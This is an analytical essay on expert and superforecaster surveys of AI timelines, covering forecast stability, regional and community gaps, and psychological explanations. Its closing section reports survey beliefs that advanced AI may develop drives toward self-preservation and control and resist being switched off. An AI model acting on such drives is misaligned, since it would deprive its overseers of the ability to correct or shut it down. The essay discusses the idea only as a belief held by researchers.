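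The other 26% of participants moved by more than the distance between credit cards and electricity in nine months. These large moves went in both directions and partly cancelled out, so the experts' average rose by only 0.2. Some of the 74% also moved. Among experts who answered both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of them switched to it. The proportion who changed their minds may be much higher, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

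Panelists' behavior could affect any correlation the panel produces. They can compare their forecasts with the published results, and those who then move towards the middle will reduce the differences between people. They may also remember what they said last time and repeat it to stay consistent, which would make their views look more settled than they are.

#### Impact is not a date

The repeated question is about how large AI's impact will be by 2040, whereas a timeline question is about when AI will reach a given level of ability. The two are related, because AI that arrives after 2040 cannot have had much effect by then. But an expert could move an AGI forecast from 2032 to 2037 and still expect the same impact by 2040. Another could keep the same AGI date but expect a larger impact after concluding that businesses will adopt AI faster.

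LEAP has not yet produced a second set of answers to any question about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the impact question as the first on which it gathered updates, and it presents the AGI forecasts from the same survey as new. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the next survey, which ran in May and June 2026 and included more questions about dates. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Experts also expected the first major harm event caused by AI around 2035, assuming one happens by 2050. The institute reports no earlier answers to either question from the same people.

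These forecasts can serve as a baseline. Murphy and colleagues planned monthly surveys for at least three years, repeating earlier questions from the second year on, to see how views change "both in aggregate and within individuals". Repeating the AGI question would come closest to directly testing whether experts keep their rank order on timelines. It would be most useful if the institute published both the correlation between rounds and the new median, separately for AGI's probability before 2100 and for its conditional date, since a panelist's forecast could be stable on one but not the other.

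### Whether an early forecaster is early about everything

People who speak of AI optimists and pessimists usually assume that a person's outlook is stable over time and that someone who expects HLMI soon also expects most other advances soon. The 2019 survey allows a test of the second assumption, because respondents forecast HLMI and also three milestones each, drawn at random from a list of more than twenty that included folding laundry, writing simple Python code and composing a Top 40 song.

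Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between how long people expected to wait for HLMI and how long they expected to wait for other milestones. Using 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people, they regressed the logarithm of the predicted wait for the milestone on the logarithm of the same person's predicted wait for HLMI. They gave each milestone its own average so that people who happened to receive hard milestones would not look like pessimists. The coefficient was 0.067 (*p* = 0.70). A second model, which treated the milestones' averages as random draws, gave 0.045 (*p* = 0.79).

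Because both quantities are logarithms, the coefficient measures how proportional differences in one carry over to the other. Suppose one researcher expects to wait twice as long for HLMI as a colleague does. If the first researcher were equally pessimistic about everything, the expected wait for each milestone would also be twice as long, and the coefficient would be 1. With the estimated coefficient of 0.067, the wait for each milestone would be only about 5% longer. The standard error of 0.165 gives a range for the coefficient from −0.26 to 0.39, which corresponds to a wait between 16% shorter and 31% longer. Taken at face value, this rules out equal pessimism about everything and suggests that researchers' forecasts for HLMI are early or late mostly for reasons specific to HLMI.

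One plausible reason is that the date of HLMI depends on progress across nearly the whole range of paid work, while a milestone depends on one task. The respondents in this analysis were given the easier definition of HLMI, which requires machines to outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A researcher could expect AI to write good code and transcribe speech within a few years, and still think that a fifth of paid tasks need judgement or manual skill that machines will lack for a century. Another might expect slow progress on each of those near-term tasks, followed by a breakthrough that solves everything else at once. Both views are coherent, and neither makes the researcher an optimist or a pessimist in general.

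#### How noise could hide a link

The result is weaker than it looks if HLMI forecasts are noisy. Noise in the quantity used for prediction shrinks the coefficient:

observed coefficient = true coefficient × intraclass correlation of the HLMI forecasts

If half of the variance in HLMI forecasts were noise, the top of the range, 0.39, would correspond to a true coefficient of 0.78. If the intraclass correlation were below about 0.39, the data could not rule out a true coefficient of 1. The correlation between two HLMI forecasts by the same person in the 2016 panel could have given a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation.

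The forecasts are probably very noisy, because many researchers have thought little about when HLMI will arrive, and many of the median years in the fixed-years format come from fitted curves.

Many of the waits in the milestone forecasts are short. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within 2 years, and the middle half of answers ran from about 1 year to 5. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between one year and two is as large as the difference between 50 years and 100, so a careless choice between "1" and "2" matters a great deal. This kind of noise makes the estimate of the coefficient less precise but does not shrink it. Having only three milestones per person also makes the estimate less precise.

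The regression also fits a single coefficient for all the milestones. People's HLMI forecasts might be only weakly related to their forecasts for laundry or Angry Birds, and much more strongly related to their forecasts for proving important theorems, where the middle half of answers ran from 10 to 50 years. The survey had about 20 people per milestone in each format, which is too few to test this.

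Question format, by contrast, may have biased the coefficient upward. If respondents had the same format for HLMI and for the milestones, as they do in ESPAI, the format alone should have produced a positive coefficient even without any general optimists. The lack of a positive coefficient therefore makes the null result a little more convincing.

The 2019 data suggest that a researcher's HLMI date does not reflect a strong general outlook on AI, though it could reflect a moderate one. Optimism about dates also seems to be separate from optimism about outcomes. In the same survey, researchers who expected HLMI to be better for humanity did not give significantly earlier or later dates for it (coefficient −0.028, standard error 0.123).

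#### What a better test would need

The simplest remedy is to ask each person more questions. Let *g* be the share of the variance in a single answer that comes from a general tendency to be early or late. The average of *k* answers then measures that tendency with reliability

*k*g ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*g*)

where 0 means that the average is pure noise and 1 means that it is a perfect measure. If *g* is 20%, three answers give a reliability of 0.43, and fourteen give 0.78.

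For 14 questions in LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues could say whether a given answer meant faster or slower progress. The questions range from driverless taxis and drug discovery to benchmark scores and electricity use. The analysis uses them to compare groups, and even at the group level the pattern is mixed. Superforecasters expected fewer driverless taxi rides than experts did, but more revenue from drugs discovered with AI. Correlating individual panelists' answers would show whether the same people expect fast progress in all of these areas. Adding the AGI forecasts from 2026 could then test whether differences between panelists last over time and extend across topics, by checking whether those who expected rapid progress in 2025 also gave the earliest AGI dates.

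ESPAI offers a larger sample. Its respondents forecast HLMI or FAOL and also several narrower tasks or occupations. With 2,778 respondents, even a weak correlation between the two kinds of forecast should be visible. Calculating it would work best within the fixed-probabilities group, where each person stated the median year directly. Adamczewski released the code for his reanalysis of the 2023 answers.

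## Comparing communities of forecasters

Lasting differences between communities are easier to study than those between individuals, because each survey can sample new members of each group and compare the groups' averages. As a result, there is more evidence about community differences.

### Where researchers studied

The best-documented gap is between researchers who took their first degree in Asia and everyone else. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast of the Asian-educated group put HLMI 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those educated in North America. Grace and colleagues found a slightly wider gap between China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, with forecasts of 28 and 76 years respectively.

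The two groups might also differ in age or eminence, so Grace and colleagues ran a regression on the logarithm of each person's horizon that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and question format. The coefficient for North America relative to Asia was 1.05 (standard error 0.21). Researchers educated in North America therefore gave horizons about exp(1.05) = 2.9 times as long as comparable researchers educated in Asia, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 4.3. Researchers educated in Europe gave horizons 1.7 times as long as those educated in Asia.

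Zhang and colleagues looked for the same gap in 2019 among 289 respondents. Their coefficient for Asia relative to North America was −0.472, which makes the Asian group's horizon about 38% shorter. Their text gives 49%, probably because they read the −0.495 from a fuller model directly as a percentage, the same mistake they made with the question-format coefficient. They also write that only question format was significant in the fuller model, but their table marks the Asian coefficient as significant too.

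Neither result survives a correction for multiple comparisons. The fuller model has 16 predictors, and if all 16 were useless and independent, there would be a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. This seems to have happened in a model of work experience, where the only significant predictor was having left blank a question about familiarity with AI safety, which went with a 41% shorter horizon. Holm's method, which Zhang and colleagues mention, multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The −0.472 comes from a model with seven predictors and has a *p*-value of about 0.04, so the corrected value is about 0.28.

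That correction is right for a search for any difference in the data, but it is too strict for a test of whether the 2016 result recurs, which involves only one comparison. Treated as such a test, the 2019 survey is a modest replication, with a plausible range from 2% to 60% shorter.

Grace and colleagues report a gap of 11 years in 2023, down from the earlier 44. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2023 figure sets Asia against all other regions combined, including Europeans, who had been closer to the Asian-educated group in 2016. Everyone's horizons had also become shorter. The overall HLMI horizon in 2023 was 24 years, and an 11-year gap around it means roughly 18 years against 29. That would give a ratio of about 0.6, much the same as in 2019. The ratio was 0.35 in 2016, although the difference between the 2016 and 2019 coefficients falls just short of significance.

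Asian-educated researchers gave earlier dates in all three surveys, which spanned seven years and had mostly different respondents. No other difference between communities of AI researchers has been replicated as consistently.

### What could produce the regional gap

Language could explain the difference, since the questions are in English and a respondent working in a second language might miss a qualification or settle for a smaller round number. But a general habit of writing smaller numbers would shrink every answer by roughly the same proportion, and the 2016 answers don't show that pattern.

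| Years until a 50% chance, 2016 survey | Asia | North America | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 | 2.5 |
| Full automation of labor | 104 | 169 | 1.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |

Both groups expected automated truck driving at nearly the same time. For the job of AI researcher, Europeans gave the earliest forecast, at 80 years. These comparisons are noisy because only 97 people across all regions answered the questions on full automation, but they give little support to a uniform shift between groups.

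Respondents may instead have read particular questions differently. If Asian-educated researchers took "every task" in the HLMI definition to mean the tasks that AI researchers usually work on, they would give early dates for HLMI and ordinary dates for truck drivers. That would not explain the twofold gap for retail work. The requirement that machines be cheaper than human workers probably doesn't explain it either, because anyone picturing a low-wage economy should give a later date.

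A third possibility is that national outlook matters, and people who grew up in countries that welcomed AI expect more of it. Place of study is only a proxy for this outlook. Many of the Asian-educated respondents now work elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues cite a misclassification rate of up to 20% when researchers use place of study to infer where someone comes from. Such errors tend to make a real gap look smaller. But the outlook can't simply be optimism about AI, because in 2023 the median Asian-educated respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, compared with medians of 5% for North America and Europe. In the 2019 data, controlling for how good respondents expected HLMI to be barely changed the regional coefficient.

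Field of work probably explains little of the 44-year gap between Asian-educated and North American-educated respondents. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 result with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked an almost identical question. The median date was 2065 among Walsh's roboticists and 2061 among his AI experts, compared with 2057 among the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey. These medians differ by at most eight years, so field could not account for the 44-year gap even if every Asian-educated respondent worked in one of these fields and every North American-educated respondent in another. Narrower specialisms and the choice of research topics in each region could still matter.

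### Workplace, seniority and citations

Academics and industry researchers in the 2019 survey gave similar dates. Academics' horizons were about 9% longer, with a plausible range from 22% shorter to 53% longer, so a moderate gap in either direction is possible. The published breakdown of the 2023 survey by workplace covers outcomes rather than dates, and both groups gave a median 5% chance of extinction.

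Interviews suggest a sharper divide. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical than frontier-lab staff that AI research done by AI would lead to explosive growth. However, 25 people chosen for their prominence cannot represent either community, and a researcher may doubt explosive growth and still expect HLMI early. The two results are also compatible, because "industry" in a survey of conference authors includes every company that publishes research. Frontier-lab staff could differ a good deal from academics without moving the industry average much.

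Citation count and experience make no visible difference to researchers' forecasts. In 2016, more-cited researchers gave slightly earlier dates and more senior ones gave slightly later dates. In 2019 both effects were reversed, and none of the four coefficients was close to significant. Such reversals are expected if the true effects are near zero. In 2023, when about 1,700 people answered on HLMI, neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect. These surveys therefore don't support the common view that younger researchers are bolder in their forecasts and older ones more doubtful.

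### Safety researchers, economists and policy researchers

These surveys did not sample AI safety researchers as a group, so they can't directly test that community's reputation for forecasting early dates. The closest measure is the 2019 question on familiarity with AI safety. Its coefficient was 0.140 (standard error 0.107), so respondents more familiar with the subject gave slightly later dates, if there was any difference. Familiarity is a poor proxy for belonging to the field, since a vision researcher can read widely about safety without working on it. The reputation may come from a few prominent forecasting groups, such as the AI Futures Project with its 2027 forecast, and such groups attract people who already find the subject urgent.

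There is better evidence for economists and policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues found small differences between LEAP's four kinds of expert, which rules out large gaps but not moderate ones. With 339 experts, the groups average about 85 members, and a comparison of two groups that size will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. If LEAP's experts disagree about dates as widely as ESPAI's respondents did, one profession's horizon could be 1.5 times another's and the difference might still not be statistically significant.

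Profession may be the wrong way to divide the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to look for "schools of thought" among its experts, which would group them by what they predict and why.

### Superforecasters

In 2022, superforecasters seemed to be a cautious community. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the XPT's superforecasters and experts disagreed more on AI questions than on any others. Besides the question about Nick Bostrom, the tournament asked when a single system would pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test. LEAP's later questions allow a comparison over time.

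| Survey | Question | Median or average expert | Median or average superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| XPT, 2022 | Year of the system that passes the tests | 2046 | 2060 |
| LEAP, 2025 | Expected level of AI's impact by 2040 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Expected level of AI's impact by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
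| LEAP, 2026 | Year AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |

Only 12 to 15 experts in the XPT answered the Bostrom question, 5 of them specialists in AI, along with about 30 superforecasters. But the gap was probably real, because it also appeared in a survey after the tournament, in which 59 experts gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2070 and 78 superforecasters gave 13%. That survey used a stricter definition of AGI, under which cheap AI could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly.

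By spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had slightly shorter timelines than experts on both questions about dates. The median expert gave an overall probability of about 40% for AGI by 2050, the figure to compare with the Bostrom question, and the median superforecaster gave a slightly higher one. The experts' figure had hardly changed since 2022, while the superforecasters' had doubled. The two surveys had different participants and definitions, and LEAP selected its experts differently, so some of the convergence may come from the change in participants.

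The impact question avoids that problem because the same people answered it in both years. The experts' lead fell from 0.36 points to 0.17 because superforecasters raised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did. LEAP has 60 superforecasters, so the 264 people who answered twice include at least 204 experts. If answers have a standard deviation of about 0.8, as estimated earlier, each gap has a standard error of about 0.12. The 2025 gap is then clearly more than chance, but the 2026 gap could be chance. The narrowing of 0.19 could also be chance, since its standard error is about 0.13.

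A forecast of AGI three years earlier is also a small difference compared with the 26 years between the median expert's 25% and 75% points. The two-year difference on software tasks is proportionally larger, because it shortens the forecast wait from about four years to two.

This evidence does not fit well with the idea that superforecasters are cautious by nature. If they had a fixed tendency to give late dates, their dates should still have been later than the experts' in 2026, regardless of how AI had progressed since 2022. They may instead have been slower to expect rapid progress in 2022 and quicker to change their minds. They could still be more cautious than experts about how much AI will change society, if not about how soon it will be capable. In late 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that superforecasters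 expected junior hires to make up 10% of new hires at big technology companies in 2040, while experts expected 7.8%. Superforecasters also expected slightly less data-centre capacity in 2030, though that difference was not significant. These views are compatible with expecting AGI in 2047.

### The public and company leaders

On LEAP's impact scale, the public average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, but the experts' average, which was already higher, rose more, so the gap grew from 0.68 points to 0.81. The public's forecast date for eight-hour software tasks was also seven years later than the experts'.

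The public does not always forecast later dates than experts. In late 2025, the institute asked when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of at least $10 billion. The public's median was the end of 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'. In Sweden, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that many members of the public thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away. ESPAI's HLMI date of 2047 was 24 years away when AI researchers gave it, so the Swedish forecasts were not obviously later than the researchers'. People outside the field may give late dates for a specialised software benchmark partly because they don't know how close AI already is to reaching it.

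Company leaders are known for the earliest dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the LEAP report's description of leaders who forecast AI that will "cure all diseases" and greatly speed up economic growth by the 2030s. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who has described superintelligence as "in sight". These are public statements by individuals, and the comparison is between the most quotable members of one community and the median of another.

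That selection can produce a large gap by itself. Suppose 20 company leaders held the same spread of views as the researchers who answered ESPAI's fixed-probabilities question in 2023, with a median horizon of 20 years for HLMI. The leader with the shortest horizon would typically say between three and four years. If reporters quoted only that person, leaders would seem to expect HLMI 16 years earlier than researchers do.

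Quotations also rarely match a survey's question. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that billion-dollar companies run by two or three people would exist within about two and a half years. LEAP's question required three companies worth $10 billion each. Leaders may well expect AI sooner than other people do, but showing this would require asking a sample of leaders the same questions as everyone else, preferably in confidence.

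### Small gaps between wide groups

Even a real gap between communities may tell us little about the people in them. Pick one Asian-educated and one North American-educated researcher at random. If region made no difference, the Asian-educated one would give the earlier date half the time. If answers on a log scale follow a bell curve within each group, the proportion is

Φ(gap between averages ÷ (√2 × standard deviation within groups))

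where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below *z*. With the 2019 gap of 0.472 and a standard deviation of 0.95, taken from the spread of HLMI answers in 2023, it comes to 64%. Even the much larger gap of 2016 would give only 78%. For experts and superforecasters on the impact scale, the same calculation gives 62% in 2025 and 56% in 2026.

In a sample drawn equally from the two regions, the 2019 gap between them would account for about 6% of the variance in HLMI dates, half the share that question format accounted for in 2023. Most of the disagreement is within groups. For example, Sarma and colleagues report that in LEAP in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

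Researchers do not seem to think their timelines are so far apart. In the 2023 ESPAI, 671 researchers reported how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much".

### Who answers the surveys

Group averages can also mislead if some kinds of people are less likely to respond. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 took part. To see who was missing, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Industry researchers responded at 61% of the base rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69% and people in Asia at 84%. In the abstract of the version they later published, Grace and colleagues described the response rates more favorably, writing that they were similar across most groups.

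Earlier surveys also overrepresented academics and less-cited researchers. In 2016, respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, while nonrespondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years. In 2019, respondents were again more likely to be academics and scored lower than nonrespondents on a measure of productivity and citations.

These imbalances have little effect on the overall date. Suppose 30% of the people invited were in Asia. At 84% of the usual response rate, they would make up about 25% of respondents. If they expect HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, the average forecast would be about half a year too late. The shortage of industry staff would have a similarly small effect even if their forecasts differed from academics' by five years.

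A link between people's opinions and their willingness to respond within a group would be a more serious problem. For example, lab employees who forecast early dates might be keener to reply than their colleagues, and weighting by region or employer could not correct for that. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in its invitations and paying $50 for about 16 minutes' work. It seems to have avoided a sample of enthusiasts, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. It also now looks less likely that new venues caused the drop in dates between 2022 and 2023, because respondents from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample where Grace and colleagues checked.

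*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses a larger survey, from June and July 2024, of 4,260 researchers who had published AI-related papers. Of these, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk and 5% named hype. The people who dominate public argument, whether they warn of extinction or dismiss AGI as marketing, therefore seem to have priorities that few researchers share.

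That does not make their *dates* unusual. The survey did not ask for dates and left AGI undefined, so a researcher who expects it in 2030 and one who expects it in 2130 could both call it inevitable. A person's greatest worry also doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives it a 10% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The coding matters too, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%. Their response rate was 7.6%, half that of ESPAI in 2023, and they offered no payment, so self-selection by people with strong views is a greater risk.

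They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Most researchers may therefore believe that AGI will come, even though most doubt that scaling, which the earliest forecasts usually depend on, will produce it.

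## Testing psychological explanations

Most disagreement about dates is within communities, so individual psychology may explain some of it. Two colleagues with the same training could give different dates because one is more hopeful, older, or worse at imagining rapid growth. People have proposed many such explanations but tested few, and much of the evidence they cite concerns how dangerous AI will be rather than when it will arrive.

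### Optimism

If optimism explains early forecasts, researchers who think HLMI will benefit humanity should expect it sooner than researchers who don't. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests a similar comparison to test for wishful thinking. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that neither the benefit researchers expected from HLMI nor their familiarity with AI safety significantly predicted when they expected it to arrive.

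A null result is informative only if the survey could have detected a real effect. As a rule, a survey has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times as large as the standard error.

| Predictor | Coefficient (standard error) | Plausible difference in horizon | Smallest reduction the survey would probably have detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of HLMI | −0.028 (0.123) | 24% shorter to 24% longer | 29% |
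| Familiarity with AI safety | 0.140 (0.107) | 7% shorter to 42% longer | 26% |
| Years since first degree | −0.089 (0.077) | 21% shorter to 6% longer | 19% |

Each row compares people one unit apart on the predictor. Zhang and colleagues do not state the units in their table, but one unit is probably one standard deviation. If the unit in the last row were one year, a researcher 20 years older than a colleague would expect HLMI in about a sixth of the time, and a sample of 289 would normally produce a much smaller standard error than the one reported.

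The survey could thus easily have missed a 20% difference between hopeful researchers and average ones. A sample of 289 people is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.16. If half the variance in both the attitude and the date is noise, the true correlation would have to be about 0.33 for the survey to usually detect it. The null results count against a strong effect of either attitude, but not against a moderate one.

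The regression also fits a straight line, which could be flat even if expectations and timelines were related. Researchers who expect HLMI to be wonderful and those who expect it to be catastrophic might both give early dates, because both think of it as powerful and close, while those who expect little good or harm give late ones.

General optimism should show up in forecasts on many subjects. The 2019 respondents' dates for HLMI were almost unrelated to their dates for narrower milestones. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, for example on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

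This could reflect optimism or a shared line of reasoning. Someone who thinks that rising benchmark scores lead to HLMI will forecast early dates for both or late dates for both, whatever their temperament. Epoch AI points out that the two forecasts don't always go together. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree largely over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI. A cleaner test of optimism would be to ask the same people for dates unrelated to AI, such as when fusion power will be cheap.

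### Wanting to live to see it

According to the Maes-Garreau hypothesis, people predict that an exciting technology will arrive near the end of their own lives because they want to believe it will come in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers and found that each date fell close to the predictor's seventieth birthday, but nobody kept the data.

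If the hypothesis is strictly true, people should forecast a wait equal to the number of years they expect to have left. Among people who expect to live to 80, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 60-year-old would say 20.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this on past predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. If the only date was for partial AI or superintelligence, he used it unchanged.

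For 55 of these predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. An earlier write-up of the project, *AI timeline predictions*, had counted 6 out of 37 (16%). They concluded that the hypothesis was false for their data.

They did not work out how many matches to expect by chance, but a rough calculation supports them. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly from 30 years before to 30 years after, about 18% of predictions would fall within five years of the expected death. Some matches would also occur because predictions of about twenty years are common. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones put AI 16 to 25 years away, and a person of about 60 who says "twenty years" will match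 their life expectancy without having thought about it.

AI Impacts later ran a simpler test on a newer version of the dataset, correlating predictors' ages with their predicted waits. The correlation was −0.017, so older people expected AI only very slightly sooner. If ages had a standard deviation of 12 years and waits one of 25, a strict lifetime effect would give a correlation of about −0.5. A few predictions of several centuries would bring that figure closer to zero by widening the spread of waits, so the near-zero correlation is good evidence against a strict effect but not conclusive.

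AI Impacts also notes that the motive fits mind uploading better than human-level AI, because uploading might directly save a person from death. That distinction is weaker for people who expect advanced AI to cure all diseases.

The main weakness of both analyses is that they use published predictions. A researcher who thinks AI is 200 years away has little reason to publish a date, and an editor has little reason to print it. People may mostly publish dates about twenty years ahead because these interest readers and are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. If so, predictors of every age will appear to agree, which would hide any lifetime effect in their private beliefs. Selection could also create a false lifetime effect if people only make predictions about technologies they hope to see.

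Surveys largely avoid this problem because they ask everyone in a defined group. The 2019 coefficient for years since first degree has the sign the hypothesis implies, but it could easily be chance. It also can't rule out a strict effect, which would make a researcher with 37 years left to live forecast a wait 18% shorter than a colleague with 45 years left. That difference is within the plausible range if one standard deviation is about eight years. The 2023 survey is more useful because its much larger sample should have detected a difference of this size, and it found no significant effect of time in the field.

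### Trouble with exponential growth

People often underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage because they picture them growing by a constant amount. Those who make this mistake more should give later dates for AI.

The mistake could change a forecast enormously. In *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse cites METR's 2025 estimate that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks now and could do half-hour tasks seven months ago. Someone who expects the doubling to continue will forecast eight-hour tasks in less than 2 years and month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) in a little over 4. Someone who instead expects task length to grow by half an hour every seven months will forecast eight-hour tasks in about 8 years and month-long tasks in 194.

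The public's later date for eight-hour tasks in the LEAP survey fits this explanation, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not test how well panelists project growth. Unfamiliarity with the benchmark could also explain the gap.

A researcher can also understand exponential growth and still doubt that it will continue. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts what they found implausible in a short reading about AI. One objected to naive extrapolation from a graph, pointing out that if Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, continued forever, transistors would become smaller than the shortest meaningful length in physics.

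Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, came close to testing whether such doubts affect dates. They showed people from three AI conferences in 2018 a chart of the computing power used to train notable AI systems, which had been doubling every 3.5 months, and asked how likely the trend was to last another five or ten years. The same people gave dates for AI that could do most human tasks. But the regression model for those dates doesn't include belief in the trend. It includes only job, region, gender and conference, and the conference people attended might itself reflect selection into communities.

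Even that comparison would measure respondents' beliefs about whether the trend will continue more than their ability to extrapolate it. Ten years of doubling every 3.5 months multiplies computing power by about 20 billion, so a respondent who did the arithmetic had good reason to say the trend would stop. To measure ability, researchers should give respondents a growth rate, tell them to assume it continues, and ask for the quantity in ten years. They can ask separately whether respondents expect the growth to continue.

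### Base rates and causal models

Some forecasters start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before, while others estimate a date from a causal model of how AI improves. Few technologies have transformed the world within a decade or two, so one might expect forecasters who prefer base rates to give later dates.

The effect of preferring base rates depends on which past cases a person chooses. Armstrong and Sotala describe how the inventor Ray Kurzweil grouped AI with computing and other technologies that had improved exponentially, which led him to expect machines to pass the Turing test by 2029. A preference for base rates can therefore explain late dates only for people who take slow change as their base rate.

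The best evidence on this comes from a small study of disagreement about risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in spring 2023 between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, but they also argued from past cases, starting with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

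| Forecast | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The institute defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The two groups almost agreed on its chance of arriving by 2100, but one group could still have expected it decades before the other. The study therefore does not show whether the difference in reasoning went with different dates for powerful AI. The institute does list how long AI will take to far surpass humans in all relevant domains among the groups' main sources of disagreement, so the difference in reasoning went with different expectations about that timing as well as about risk.

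The study also does not show that the way people reasoned caused the disagreement. The institute recruited people because they disagreed about risk, and it did not measure their preference for base rates. Since most of the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts, the study cannot separate the effects of reasoning style from those of community.

### Field's survey of risk and timing

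Field studied beliefs about AI risk more systematically. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses, most of them from academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements about AI. They then read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

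Field found two sets of beliefs, and experts who held one belief in a set tended to hold the others. The first set describes AI as a controllable tool. It includes the beliefs that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The second describes AI as an uncontrollable agent, and includes the beliefs that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. These correlations don't show that experts divide into two camps, because they would also appear if most experts stood somewhere in between.

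Experts who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Among the rest, 41% agreed. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with different goals will pursue similar subgoals such as self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. (Field's abstract states that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew at least a fair amount about it.)

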